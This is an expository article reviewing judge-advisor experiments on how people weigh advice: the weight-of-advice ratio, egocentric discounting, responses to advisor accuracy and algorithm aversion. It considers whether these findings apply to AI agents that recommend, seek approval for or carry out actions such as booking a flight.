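# Do findings on how people weigh advice apply to AI agents that act?

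## What is a judge-advisor experiment, and what changes when the AI acts?

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory procedure for measuring how far people change an answer after seeing someone else's. One participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. The advisor cannot decide anything. Psychologists then compute the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moved toward the advisor's answer, as a fraction of the distance between that answer and the judge's first one.

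Software can take the advisor's place in this procedure. An advisory AI suggests something, such as a price or a diagnosis, and its output takes effect only if a person acts on it. An acting AI, or AI agent, carries out the decision itself, for example by paying a price. Decades of experiments describe how people treat advice. Whether their findings also apply to how people and AI agents will get along depends on how much of the procedure remains the same once the advisor can act.

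### How the procedure runs

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the "judge-advisor system" in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they did so because of a gap between established research on people who decide alone and on groups whose members decide together as equals. Neither covers a patient who consults a doctor or a manager who hears out her staff before she signs, where several people contribute but one decides. Sniezek and Buckley therefore gave the judge, meaning the person who decides, and the advisor unequal roles, and made the judge responsible for the outcome.

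In a judge-advisor experiment reported in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025), 83 German university students played meteorologists and estimated the yearly rainfall in 72 Asian cities that they were unlikely to know. For each city, the computer displayed between zero and five readings from weather stations, all equally precise and subject to random error. The students typed an initial estimate between 1 and 5,000 millimetres and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then went through the whole list again. This time the screen showed their initial estimate, the number of readings behind it and their confidence rating. It also showed the estimate of a fictional colleague who had readings from other stations, and the number of those readings. The students then typed a final estimate and a new confidence rating.

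Everyone received €6 or course credit for turning up. Students could also earn a bonus based on how far their final estimates missed the true values on average: €3 for less than 10 per cent, €2 for less than 15 and €1 for less than 20. Because only the final estimates counted towards the bonus, students had a reason to make the best use of the colleague's number and no financial reason to defend their first answers.

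Schultze and Chen told the students that the colleague did not exist and that a computer generated the advice to mimic an average participant. Treffenstädt observes that in many of these experiments the advisor is either a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study. An AI model's answer can be used as the advice without any change to the procedure.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, the judge sees advice without asking for it. Judge and advisor are strangers who won't deal with each other again, the decision takes minutes, and the only consequence is often a payment at the end of the session. Someone who uses an AI assistant at work has asked for the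 help, has probably used the same system before, and will have to live with the result. So even applying the laboratory findings to an AI that only gives advice extends them somewhat beyond the conditions studied.

Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, sorted the research into inputs, process and outputs. Later reviewers still use this framework, and Kämmer and colleagues begin where the 2006 review ends. The inputs include the judge's initial opinion and confidence in it, what the judge knows about the advisor, the number of advisors, whether the advice is optional or imposed, the kind of task and the rewards on offer. Process means the contact between judge and advisor, which can range from a conversation in person to complete anonymity. The outputs are the judge's use of the advice and the judge's accuracy and confidence afterwards. Because all of these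 outputs concern the judge, the framework has no category for an outcome that the advisor brings about alone, and there was little reason to include one in 2006.

### The weight of advice

The usual score, for which researchers often cite Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, as an early source, is a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

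Suppose a traveller thinks €200 is the right amount to spend on a flight. An advisor suggests €300, and the traveller settles on €230. The advice was €100 above the initial estimate and the traveller moved €30 towards it, so the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) expresses the same relationship as a weighted mean, which here gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 230. A weight of 0 means the judge (here, the traveller) kept the initial estimate, and a weight of 1 means the judge fully adopted the advice. Values in between are compromises, with 0.5 at the midpoint.

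Whether a weight of 0.3 is too high or too low depends on who knows more. Bednarik and Schultze work out the best weight for advice when both parties' errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth. This weight is the judge's error variance (a measure of how widely the judge's errors scatter) divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's error variances. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75; if the two are equal, it is 0.5. In the rainfall task, a student with one reading should therefore give a weight of 0.75 to the estimate of a colleague with three. Egocentric discounting is giving advice less weight than its relative accuracy warrants.

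The ratio has limitations that matter when applying its results to a new setting. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. Schultze and Chen had to drop four of almost six thousand trials for this reason. The number lost is trivial, but a judge who finds that an advisor agrees with them has learned something that the ratio can't measure.

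Advice very close to the initial estimate causes more trouble. If the traveller starts at €200, the advisor suggests €202, and the traveller ends at €205, perhaps because it is a rounder figure, the weight is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. Had the advisor suggested €300, the same five-euro move would have produced a weight of 0.05. When the denominator is small, a small change in the judge's answer can produce a very large weight, and a few such trials can shift an average substantially.

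Weights outside 0 to 1 also occur when the advice is far from the first estimate. A traveller who starts at €200, hears €300 and drops to €190 scores −0.1, and one who rises to €320 scores 1.2. Neither is necessarily making a mistake, since people sometimes reconsider a question for their own reasons between answers. Researchers commonly set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

Schultze and Chen set weights below −1 to −1, instead of setting all negative weights to 0, because the usual rule can distort the average. On some trials the fictional colleague had no readings and merely guessed, so the right weight was 0, and the researchers wanted to know whether students would give such advice any weight. Suppose two students ignore the guess but change their answers slightly anyway, one towards it and one away from it, with weights of 0.2 and −0.2. Their average is 0, but setting the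 negative weight to 0 raises it to 0.1, which looks like a readiness to follow worthless advice. Even with the wider limits, Schultze and Chen had to set 168 weights to 1 and 14 to −1, together about 3 per cent of the total.

Averages can mislead even when every individual score is sound. A mean weight of 0.3 over ten trials could come from a judge who moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice each time, or from one who declined the advice seven times and adopted it fully three times. The difference matters little for measuring how influential an advisor was, but it matters a great deal if the judge is about to lose the option of compromising.

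Finally, the ratio only works for numerical answers, and many decisions aren't numerical. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, separates judgment tasks, in which the judge estimates a quantity, from choice tasks, in which the judge picks one of several options. For choices, researchers usually count how often the judge's pick matches the advisor's. Treffenstädt points out that this measure is coarse unless the judge makes many decisions, which is why researchers often prefer numerical tasks. According to Chang, some studies also skip the initial decision, so they count a judge who would have picked the same option without advice as having followed it. Chang reports that Bonaccio and Dalal suggested recording changes in the judge's confidence alongside changes in the choice. Most of what people ask AI systems to do looks more like a choice task than a rainfall estimate.

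### Three ways to book a flight

Suppose a person has to be in Berlin by noon on Friday and uses an AI system to arrange the trip. The system might run the same search and choose the same flight in each of the following cases. The cases differ in when the person sees the result and what they can still do about it.

In the simplest case, the AI recommends a flight and gives its price, perhaps with reasons. The person reads this before paying for anything and can compare the flight with one they had already found. They can book the AI's flight, their own, or one that departs between the two. If they do nothing, no flight is booked. This is close to a judge-advisor experiment, and it matches one fully if the person had chosen a flight before looking at the AI's.

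The AI can also propose an action and wait. It selects the flight, fills in the passenger's details and stops at the payment page. This is an approval step, a point at which the person must accept or reject a proposed action before the system carries it out. The person still sees the flight before the purchase and makes the final decision, but can only choose yes or no. If they reject the flight, they still don't have a booking. They may explain the objection and wait for another proposal, or book a flight without the system.

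When the AI acts instead, the person states what they need, maybe with a price ceiling, and the system buys the ticket. The person first sees the particular flight in the confirmation. This is delegation, which means letting another party decide and act, usually before knowing what it will do. The person may be able to cancel, but that is a new decision about a ticket already bought, and it often costs money.

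| | AI recommends | AI proposes and waits | AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A suggested flight | A completed booking, not yet paid for | A confirmation |
| When they see it | Before the purchase | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
| What they can do then | Decline, compromise or adopt | Accept or reject | Keep or cancel |
| Who completes the purchase | The person | The AI, if the person accepts | The AI |

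A single product can combine all of these. An assistant might suggest hotels, ask before spending more than a set sum, and buy train tickets unprompted, so the labels apply to each decision rather than to the whole system.

In the worked example, the traveller's own figure was €200 and the AI's is €300. When the AI recommends, the traveller can settle on €230, which gives a weight of advice of 0.3. When the AI proposes a €300 ticket and waits for approval, the traveller can't choose €230. They either accept and pay €300, which the formula scores as 1, or reject the ticket and are back where they started. When the AI acts, it pays €300. A researcher could put that figure into the formula and again get 1, but the score would not measure the traveller's opinion, because the purchase reflects what the system had permission to do. A traveller who would have gladly taken the advice and one who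 would have declined it both score 1. The traveller gives no final estimate, and often no initial one either, since many people hand over a task so that they don't have to work out an answer.

The weights from decades of experiments might still help us understand how people treat an AI that acts, if they reflect a general opinion of the advisor that people carry from one arrangement to the next. In that case, someone who gives an AI's advice a high weight should also be quicker to let it act and should set it looser limits. This link is uncertain, because asking someone which of two agents should handle a task measures source preference, and a person can prefer one source while giving another's advice just as much weight. The judge's role may also move to the AI. An AI agent that receives a suggestion from its user or another program and then chooses a course of action is in the position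 of a judge, and one can ask how much weight it gives the suggestion.

The least encouraging possibility is that the weights depend on the experimental procedure. If people discount advice because they have their own answer and know their reasons for it, the effect would not arise when an agent books a flight unprompted, before the person has an answer. If they discount it because they think poorly of the advisor, the same doubt could keep them from delegating to an agent. Which findings carry over therefore depends on why people give advice the weight they do.

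## Why do people give advice less weight than it deserves?

In judge-advisor experiments, people move a little over a third of the way towards the advice on average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants, and found a pooled weight of advice of 0.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). This is below the benchmark of 0.5 for an equally good advisor, so people do discount advice, but it is above the figure of about 0.3 that earlier researchers often quoted.

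### How much the weight varies

The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average, and individual results vary far more. Bailey and colleagues attribute less than 1 per cent of the variation to sampling error, 57 per cent to differences between results from the same sample, and 43 per cent to differences between studies. Their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, so if the results follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between 0.07 and 0.71. For example, one group of American online workers estimating life expectancy in various countries gave advice a weight of 0.16, while another group of online workers considering a car purchase gave it 0.71.

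People also differ from one another within a single experiment. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, the average weight was 0.37, and about half of the variation came from stable differences between participants.

To explain the variation, Bailey and colleagues coded the judges' age, gender and culture, the kind of question, whether accuracy earned money, and what the judges learned about the advisor. Age, gender and culture made no difference. Judges gave advice more weight when the question had no single correct answer, and rewards for accuracy also predicted the weight. But when the researchers analysed these factors together, only the description of the advisor had an independent effect. Judges gave a weight of 0.32 to advisors described unfavourably, such as novices, 0.37 to those described neutrally, often as "another participant", and 0.48 to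 those described favourably, such as experts.

The actual accuracy of the advice also predicted its weight when Bailey and colleagues tested it alone, but they could code accuracy for only 35 per cent of the results and left it out of the joint analysis. They therefore can't show that an advisor's reputation matters more than the advisor's accuracy. The difference in weight between poor and neutral advisors is also uncertain. It is statistically significant in the joint analysis (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat the two weights as equal in their discussion. They suggest that people treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one because the risk of bad advice matters more to them than the chance of good advice.

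The true average may be somewhat below 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights are missing from the published record. The usual practice of setting negative weights to 0 also inflates the average.

### People often refuse advice outright

The average of 0.39 also doesn't show how often judges ignore one estimate entirely. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009), judges used only one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases. They took the plain average in about 20 per cent and combined the two unequally in the remaining 30 per cent or so.

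Soll and Larrick also developed the PAR model to work out when choosing one estimate is better than averaging the two. It depends on the probability that the judge can tell who is better (P), the difference in ability (A), and the redundancy of the two estimates, or how much information they share (R). Choosing works best when one person is much better than the other and the judge can easily tell which. A shared bias further favors choosing, because averaging can't remove an error that both people make. In most other situations averaging is more accurate, so the judges in these experiments chose more often than they should have.

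A statistical model can separate the two behaviours. In the model that Himmelstein (2022) describes, the judge first decides whether to decline, adopt or compromise, which Himmelstein treats as a quick decision that takes little effort. Only a judge who compromises then has to work out how far to move. This lets a researcher see which step an influence affects. An advisor's good reputation, for instance, might reduce the number of people who decline, or it might leave that number unchanged and make the compromisers move further. Himmelstein reanalysed three earlier studies, and in each one the weights had three peaks.

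In a 2026 conference abstract, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised, and relatively rarely adopted the advice in full. But studies and participants differed widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

This is consistent with Soll and Larrick, who found that people chose one answer in nearly half of cases and compromised, by mixing the two answers equally or unequally, in slightly more than half. Helmer and colleagues add that people who choose seem mostly to choose their own answer.

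The pooled weight could be low largely because some judges decline the advice altogether. Suppose, in an invented example, that out of 100 judges, 35 decline the advice, 10 adopt it and 55 settle exactly halfway between it and their own estimate. The average weight is (35 × 0 + 10 × 1 + 55 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or 0.375, which is close to the figure Bailey and colleagues found. Every judge who compromised gave the advice the same weight as their own estimate, so the average falls below 0.5 only because more judges declined the advice than adopted it.

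### Why one's own answer counts for more

People are fairly good at combining estimates when neither is their own. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, despite receiving identical feedback about past accuracy. *The neural underpinnings of an optimal exploitation of social information under uncertainty* reports that 29 players came close to the best possible weighting of two other players' estimates, but most of them underused another player's estimate when the alternative was their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that a prior opinion biases how judges weigh later advice.

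Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Social information use and social information waste* that participants in advice-taking experiments use new evidence efficiently when it doesn't come from other people. A general difficulty with changing their minds therefore doesn't explain why people underweight advice. An explanation has to account for what is special about a judge's own answer. Jaquiery reviews the main proposed explanations in the thesis chapter *Context of advice* and concludes that none has withstood testing.

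Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) proposed that judges discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not the advisor's, and can therefore find more support for their own. To an outsider, the two opinions are on an equal footing, as Yaniv and Milyavsky explain in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*. Some evidence fits this account. Jaquiery reports that judges in a study by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) discounted advice less when asked to think of reasons why it might be correct, and more when asked to think of reasons why it might be wrong.

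Trouche and colleagues (2018) tested the account by secretly presenting judges' initial estimates to them as advice, and the advice as their initial estimates. If judges favour the answer they have reasons for, they should have stayed near their real initial estimate. Instead, they favoured whichever number they believed was theirs. Jaquiery considers this a serious problem for the account, because a new label doesn't give anyone new evidence. But the test doesn't rule out that people who take a number for their own assume they had good reasons for it, even if they can't remember any.

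Judges might also believe that they are better at the task. Harvey and Fischer suggested this early on, and it resembles the finding that drivers on average rate themselves as better than average. Judges' confidence does affect how much weight they give advice. Gino and Moore (2007) asked people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph, and the judges discounted advice less when the photograph was blurred. Wang and Du (2018) found the same with a blurred picture of a jar of coins, and the judges' lower confidence accounted for the whole effect. In *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex*, participants also gave less weight to a peer's answer when they had better grounds for certainty about their own.

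Soll and Mannes had data on both how judges rated their ability relative to the advisor's and how much they used the advice, so they could check whether overconfidence fully explains the discount. Jaquiery reports that the judges gave the advice less weight than even their own ratings justified, so overconfidence can explain only part of the discount.

A third explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. For example, people first asked whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than 2,000 feet give much lower estimates of its height than people first asked about 45,500 feet. A judge's initial estimate could affect the final one in the same way. Harvey and Harries (2004) tested this by switching the labels on the initial estimate and the advice, and judges again leaned towards the number labelled as their own. If anchoring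 were the cause, they should have leaned towards their initial estimate whatever its label. Morin and colleagues add that discounting persists when people complete several unrelated estimation tasks between their first and last answers, which should weaken any anchor.

Anchoring may better explain the opposite mistake of giving advice too much weight. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told judges that the numbers they were shown came from a random number generator. The judges still gave the numbers some weight, roughly as much as they gave to advice from people who weren't labeled as highly expert. If advice acts as an anchor, it will pull the final estimate toward it even when the judge knows the advice is worthless.

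People may also discount advice because they value the product of their own work, since they work out their own answer but only read the advisor's. Morin and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, citing experiments in which participants guess which of two urns a ball came from. Each participant sees one ball and the guesses of earlier players, neither of which takes any work to obtain, yet participants still underuse the guesses. Individualistic Western values are an unlikely cause, since researchers have found discounting in Japan and China and among executives of 24 nationalities.

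Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information in lab studies*, tested whether information from others feels riskier than information people find themselves. In an online farming game, 240 British adults learned which of two crops to grow by copying others or by exploring for themselves. They then chose between a sure gain and a lottery that was equally risky in both conditions, so any difference in their choices should have come from how they had learned. As the title indicates, the result counts against perceived risk as the reason people underuse social information.

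The two label-switching experiments are the most informative of these tests because they show that people favour a number simply because they believe it is their own. People who delegate a task often have no answer in mind, and without one they can't hold that belief.

### Advice that is very close or very far away

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their initial estimate, but Jaquiery describes three conflicting patterns. Yaniv (2004) found that judges gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. Hütter and Ache (2016) found the reverse. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that judges gave the least weight to advice that was either very close or very far away. Himmelstein, whose reanalysis included their data, also reports that judges discounted advice that was too similar or too different.

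Moussaïd and colleagues (2013) provide a plausible explanation for the curve. When the advice was close to their initial estimate, people kept their answer and became more confident in it. When it was moderately distant, they moved towards it, and when it was very distant, they generally ignored it. People can therefore give advice a low weight either because it confirms their answer or because they don't believe it. A traveller who expects to spend €200 on a flight and hears €205 may stay at €200 and feel reassured. Another who hears €900 may stay at €200 because the advice seems absurd. Both give the advice a weight of 0, but the first trusts the advisor more than before and the second probably trusts the advisor less.

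People with several advisors tend to give less weight to opinions far from their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students 24 questions about the dates of historical events. After making their first estimates, the students saw two, four or eight opinions drawn at random from those of 90 other people, and could earn a bonus for accurate final answers. The advice made their answers substantially more accurate, but they could have gained more from it. The students tended to disregard the opinions furthest from their own, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming.

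Yaniv and Milyavsky found that dropping the opinions furthest from the group's consensus improves accuracy. The students instead dropped the opinions furthest from their own first answer, so a student whose answer was badly wrong would have dropped the opinions that could have corrected it.

This makes it harder to tell from a low weight how much a judge trusts an advisor. Experiments that use mostly distant advice may find more refusals than those that use moderate advice, even if the judges think equally well of the advisors. The same could happen with an AI system that tends to suggest things its users hadn't considered.

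### Is discounting a mistake?

Morin and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in five kinds of task outside judge-advisor experiments, including games in which players choose between two options with uncertain payoffs and can see what others chose. They found 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. But in the main text they count three publications as exceptions, or five with ambiguous cases, and these include studies that found no bias.

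The ratio of 45 to four doesn't estimate how often people underuse advice. Morin and colleagues say their review isn't quantitative proof, and for at least one kind of task they left out studies that could have detected a bias but didn't mention one. All 40 judge-advisor experiments they list had an average weight on advice below 0.5 in at least one condition, which is a fairly lenient test. They also note that people who must request information from others tend to request too much, even when it is worthless. Still, economists, social psychologists and researchers on cultural evolution found underuse independently, and none of their theories had predicted it.

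The main objection is that a weight below 0.5 may be reasonable when the judge doesn't know how good the advisor is. Morin and colleagues discuss a model by Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman in which a person may assume anything about a stranger's competence. If people believe they know more than others, they can rationally discount what others say and treat disagreement as evidence that the other person is unreliable.

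Jaquiery argues more broadly that it can be reasonable to discount advice. In everyday life, an advisor may want to mislead you, as when a colleague talks you out of applying for a promotion that she wants herself. An honest advisor may give your problem less thought than you have, or may not know your preferences, and you may misunderstand what they tell you. Your own opinion has none of these drawbacks, so it would make sense to trust it more by default. People would then bring this habit into the laboratory. Jaquiery supports the argument with computer simulations of evolution, in which conditions like these can make discounting advantageous.

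Morin and colleagues answer the first argument by asking why people would think they know more than a random stranger about a subject neither knows well. The model assumes this belief without explaining it. Bednarik and Schultze argue that if judge and advisor come from the same population and there is no valid information about who is better, the judge should assume equal ability and average their estimates. Ignorance about the advisor is therefore a reason for equal weights, unless the judge has reason to think strangers are worse.

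The argument from habit supplies such a ground, since it depends on the risks of advice in general. It is weaker for advice from several people. According to Jaquiery, Yaniv and Milyavsky found that judges discounted the advice of eight people as much as that of two. Minson and Mueller (2012) told judges whether an estimate came from one person or from a pair, and the judges gave both almost the same weight. One stranger might well be careless or dishonest, but eight independent strangers are much less likely to all be wrong in the same way. Jaquiery accepts that giving little or no extra weight to advice from more people is far harder to defend, but says it could result from how these studies presented the estimates.

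Some evidence also counts against the idea that people discount advice to protect themselves from manipulation. If they did, they should trust what someone tells them less than what they see that person do, because actions are less likely to be meant to influence them. But Morin and colleagues cite an experiment, similar to the urn tasks, in which participants were more likely to follow the previous player's advice than to imitate that player's action. They call this evidence only suggestive, because few studies make clear whether other participants intended to share their answers.

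The habit of relying on one's own information can be sensible in general and still lose people money in a particular setting. In the urn experiments, participants gave up a considerable part of their possible earnings by relying on their own information when they should have followed others. They lost almost nothing when they did follow others.

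## How well do people adjust to an advisor's accuracy?

Discounting would do little harm if people mainly discounted poor advice. To do that, they need to know how good an advisor is. They can learn this by being told, by judging the advice itself, or by comparing the advice with the correct answers afterwards. In experiments on each of these, people usually give better advisors more weight. But they tend to underestimate how much advisors differ, and they give some weight even to advice they know is worthless.

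### Stated accuracy

In the pooled results, people gave more weight to advice when the advisor was described favourably, often with just a label such as "expert". An AI system may instead come with an accuracy figure. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla think people are likely to learn an advisor's accuracy rate, among other things, because industries that adopt AI focus on how accurate their models are.

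*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge-advisor experiment in which the advice came from an algorithm, a human expert or a "human-in-the-loop" system, which combines an algorithm's output with a person's judgment. Participants used advice from every source more when they had explicit information about its accuracy, and they used the more accurate sources most, whatever their type.

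Cillo and colleagues found that participants who were given no accuracy figure expected the combined system to be more accurate than either the algorithm or the expert, but didn't use its advice more. For each type of source, however, those who thought it more accurate used its advice more. A general belief that one kind of advisor is better may therefore matter less than what a person thinks of the particular advisor.

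People also judge an advisor's accuracy only roughly when they are told the advisor's record. One of three experiments in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) illustrates this. In it, 132 students estimated the weight of objects, such as a hammer and an umbrella, that they could see but not touch. Some students received advice from the best, the median or the worst of 61 earlier participants and were told the advisor's rank. A control group received no advice.

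The best advisor's estimates missed the true weights by 33 per cent on average, the median advisor's by 150 per cent and the worst advisor's by 523 per cent. Afterwards, students guessed that these errors were 23, 44 and 134 per cent. They recognised that the worst advisor was clearly worse than the other two, but their guesses for the best and median advisors did not differ significantly, even though they knew that one had ranked first and the other thirty-first. A rank doesn't reveal the size of an advisor's errors, however, so the students had to infer that from the advice.

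### Advice that people know is useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that tested whether anchoring explains why judges move even towards useless advice. Some judges might do so on purpose, perhaps because they suspect that the numbers contain some information, but the effect remained when the experiments controlled for intentional use. The anchoring effect also did not depend on the quality of the advice. Schultze's 2010 dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), had already reported that judges could not fully discount useless advice.

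Politeness could have a similar effect. Treffenstädt cites Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that judges make at least a token move towards advice because an advisor they ignore might stop helping. That is plausible between colleagues, but a token move would be intentional, so politeness can't explain the effect that remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use.

If anchoring pulls all judges toward the advice equally, whatever its quality, then part of every measured weight doesn't reflect trust. For example, if anchoring alone produces a weight of 0.1, a judge who gives an advisor a weight of 0.1 doesn't trust the advisor at all, and a judge who gives 0.3 trusts the advisor less than that weight suggests.

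### Judging an advisor from the advice itself

In another of the 2025 experiments, Schultze and colleagues told only half the students how good their advisor was. The students estimated distances between European capitals, first on ten practice questions without advice and then on twenty more with it. Their advisor was either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. The students also guessed their advisor's average error. The researchers analysed the answers of 160 students.

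| | Best advisor | Worst advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | 22% | 146% |
| Average guess of students who knew the rank | 22% | 58% |
| Average guess of students who did not | 37% | 49% |

Students who didn't know the rank could still tell the advisors apart, but they estimated the gap between them at 12 percentage points when it was 124. Knowing the rank widened the perceived gap to 36 points, but the students still greatly underestimated how bad the worst advisor was.

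People can detect some bad advice because it is implausible. Schultze and colleagues point out that someone who can't say whether Rome is 1,500 or 2,000 kilometres from London will still reject 30,000 kilometres. But checking for plausibility is little help in telling a good advisor from a mediocre one.

Judges can also compare the advice with their own answer, but how much they learn from a disagreement depends on how much they know. In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice that was far from their own answer, and that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. This makes sense because a large disagreement with a knowledgeable judge suggests that the advisor is wrong, whereas a judge who knows little could just as well be the one who is wrong. Agreement can mislead judges, since two people who learned geography from the same faulty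 map will confirm each other's errors.

The advisor's confidence is another cue. One experiment on expert advice tested five possible influences on whether judges gave the same answer as the advisor: the judge's trust, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, an earlier relationship between the two, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence both correlated with matching the advisor, but only confidence was a significant predictor when the researchers analysed all five influences together. Trust may still matter, because they used stepwise regression, which can drop one influence because it overlaps with a stronger one. It is more worrying that accuracy did not predict matching, since judges who go by confidence will follow an advisor who is confident but wrong.

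### What judges learn from receiving advice

Judge-advisor experiments usually measure how advice changes the answer to one question. Schultze and colleagues also examined whether it improves the estimates judges make on later questions before seeing any advice on them. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between capitals. After the practice questions, one group received advice from the same earlier participant every time, another from a participant drawn at random for each question, and a third received none.

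The students didn't learn how accurate their advisors were. Even so, their initial estimates on later questions were off by an average of 49 per cent with a constant advisor and 46 per cent with changing advisors, compared with 70 per cent without advice. Schultze and colleagues think the students adopted part of the advisor's sense of scale. A student who regularly guesses shorter distances than the advisor can start guessing longer ones without remembering any particular answer.

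The quality of the advice made no measurable difference to learning overall in this experiment, possibly because the advisors were too similar, but it did matter when the researchers compared the best advisor with the worst. Students with the best advisor reduced the average error of their initial estimates from 68 to 32 per cent if they knew the advisor's rank, and from 56 to 37 per cent if they didn't. These two improvements did not differ significantly. The average error of students with the worst advisor did not change significantly, so bad advice didn't clearly damage their later estimates.

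Learning accounted for most of the benefit of advice. In the first experiment, the final estimates of students who received advice had an average error of 43 per cent, 28 percentage points lower than the control group's 71 per cent. Moving towards the advice on each question contributed only 5 of those points. The rest, about 83 per cent of the benefit, was already present in the initial estimates. This share is approximate because the control group's errors varied widely, and a few very inaccurate students could have raised its average. Schultze and colleagues expect less learning when judge and advisor understand the task equally well from the start.

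The weight of advice doesn't measure this kind of influence. Suppose a student guesses 1,000 kilometres, hears 2,000 and settles on 1,300, which gives a weight of 0.3. After twenty questions, the advice has led the student to guess larger distances. On a similar question, the student guesses 1,800, hears 2,000 and settles on 1,860. The weight is again 0.3, although the advisor has had far more influence on the second answer.

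### When judges see the correct answers

Judges who see the correct answer after each question can track the advisor's performance. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight judges gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Judges formed opinions of advisors quickly but revised them asymmetrically, which implies that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. According to the summary of these findings in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), judges made more use of good advisors but treated average and poor ones much alike.

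Losing trust faster than gaining it can be reasonable. Suppose good advisors give a bad answer 5 per cent of the time and poor advisors 40 per cent, and a judge initially thinks an advisor is equally likely to be either. After one bad answer, the probability that the advisor is good falls from 50 to 11 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.45). After one good answer, it rises only to 61 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.55). The judge would need five good answers to make up for one bad one, because good answers are common from both kinds of advisor and bad answers are rare from good ones. To show that judges overreact, an experiment therefore has to show that they lose more trust than the error warrants, or that they lose more trust in one advisor than in another with the same record.

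Treffenstädt cites experiments by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which judges gave too little weight to statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they received feedback on the outcomes.

### When an algorithm makes a mistake

Much of the later research on algorithms' mistakes starts from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm aversion* (2015). According to Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues' *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), its main finding was that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred to delegate a forecasting task to another person rather than to the algorithm. They did so even when they had seen that the algorithm was more accurate than both themselves and that person.

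This finding is about which source people prefer to make a forecast, not how much weight they give to advice. It is also more than a decade old, and Gill and colleagues note that early research focused mainly on statistical models, which no longer represent the AI used in many fields.

Later experiments that did measure the weight of advice partly support the original finding. Gill and colleagues report that Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after a round of bad advice, people discounted an algorithm's advice considerably more sharply than a human expert's. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) found a similar difference in financial forecasting. But Gill and colleagues also list six studies published between 2019 and 2023 in which people relied more on algorithms after seeing them make accurate predictions. Chong and colleagues (2022) found that inaccurate advice from an algorithm made people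 less confident in their own judgment as well as in the algorithm, which could make them more dependent on later advice.

Leffrang and colleagues tested whether people recovered from an advisor's early mistake over ten rounds of forecasting. They asked 100 people in the United Kingdom, 87 of whom remained in the analysis, to play managers of a flood protection organisation. In each round, participants saw a chart of past water levels and forecast the next turning point. They then saw an advisor's forecast, revised their own, and learned the actual level. Every centimetre of error reduced their bonus. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm and half believed it came from a human expert, but the forecasts were identical. The advisor's first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30 per cent of their initial tokens, but the other nine forecasts were good.

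The mistake did not clearly reduce the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice more than the weight they gave the expert's. From the first round to the second, the change in weight differed between the groups by only 0.007 (standard error 0.137). The true difference could be more than 0.25 in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial extra penalty for algorithms. From the second round to the tenth, the weight of the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than that of the expert's, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Only the adjusted difference was significant at the 5 per cent level.

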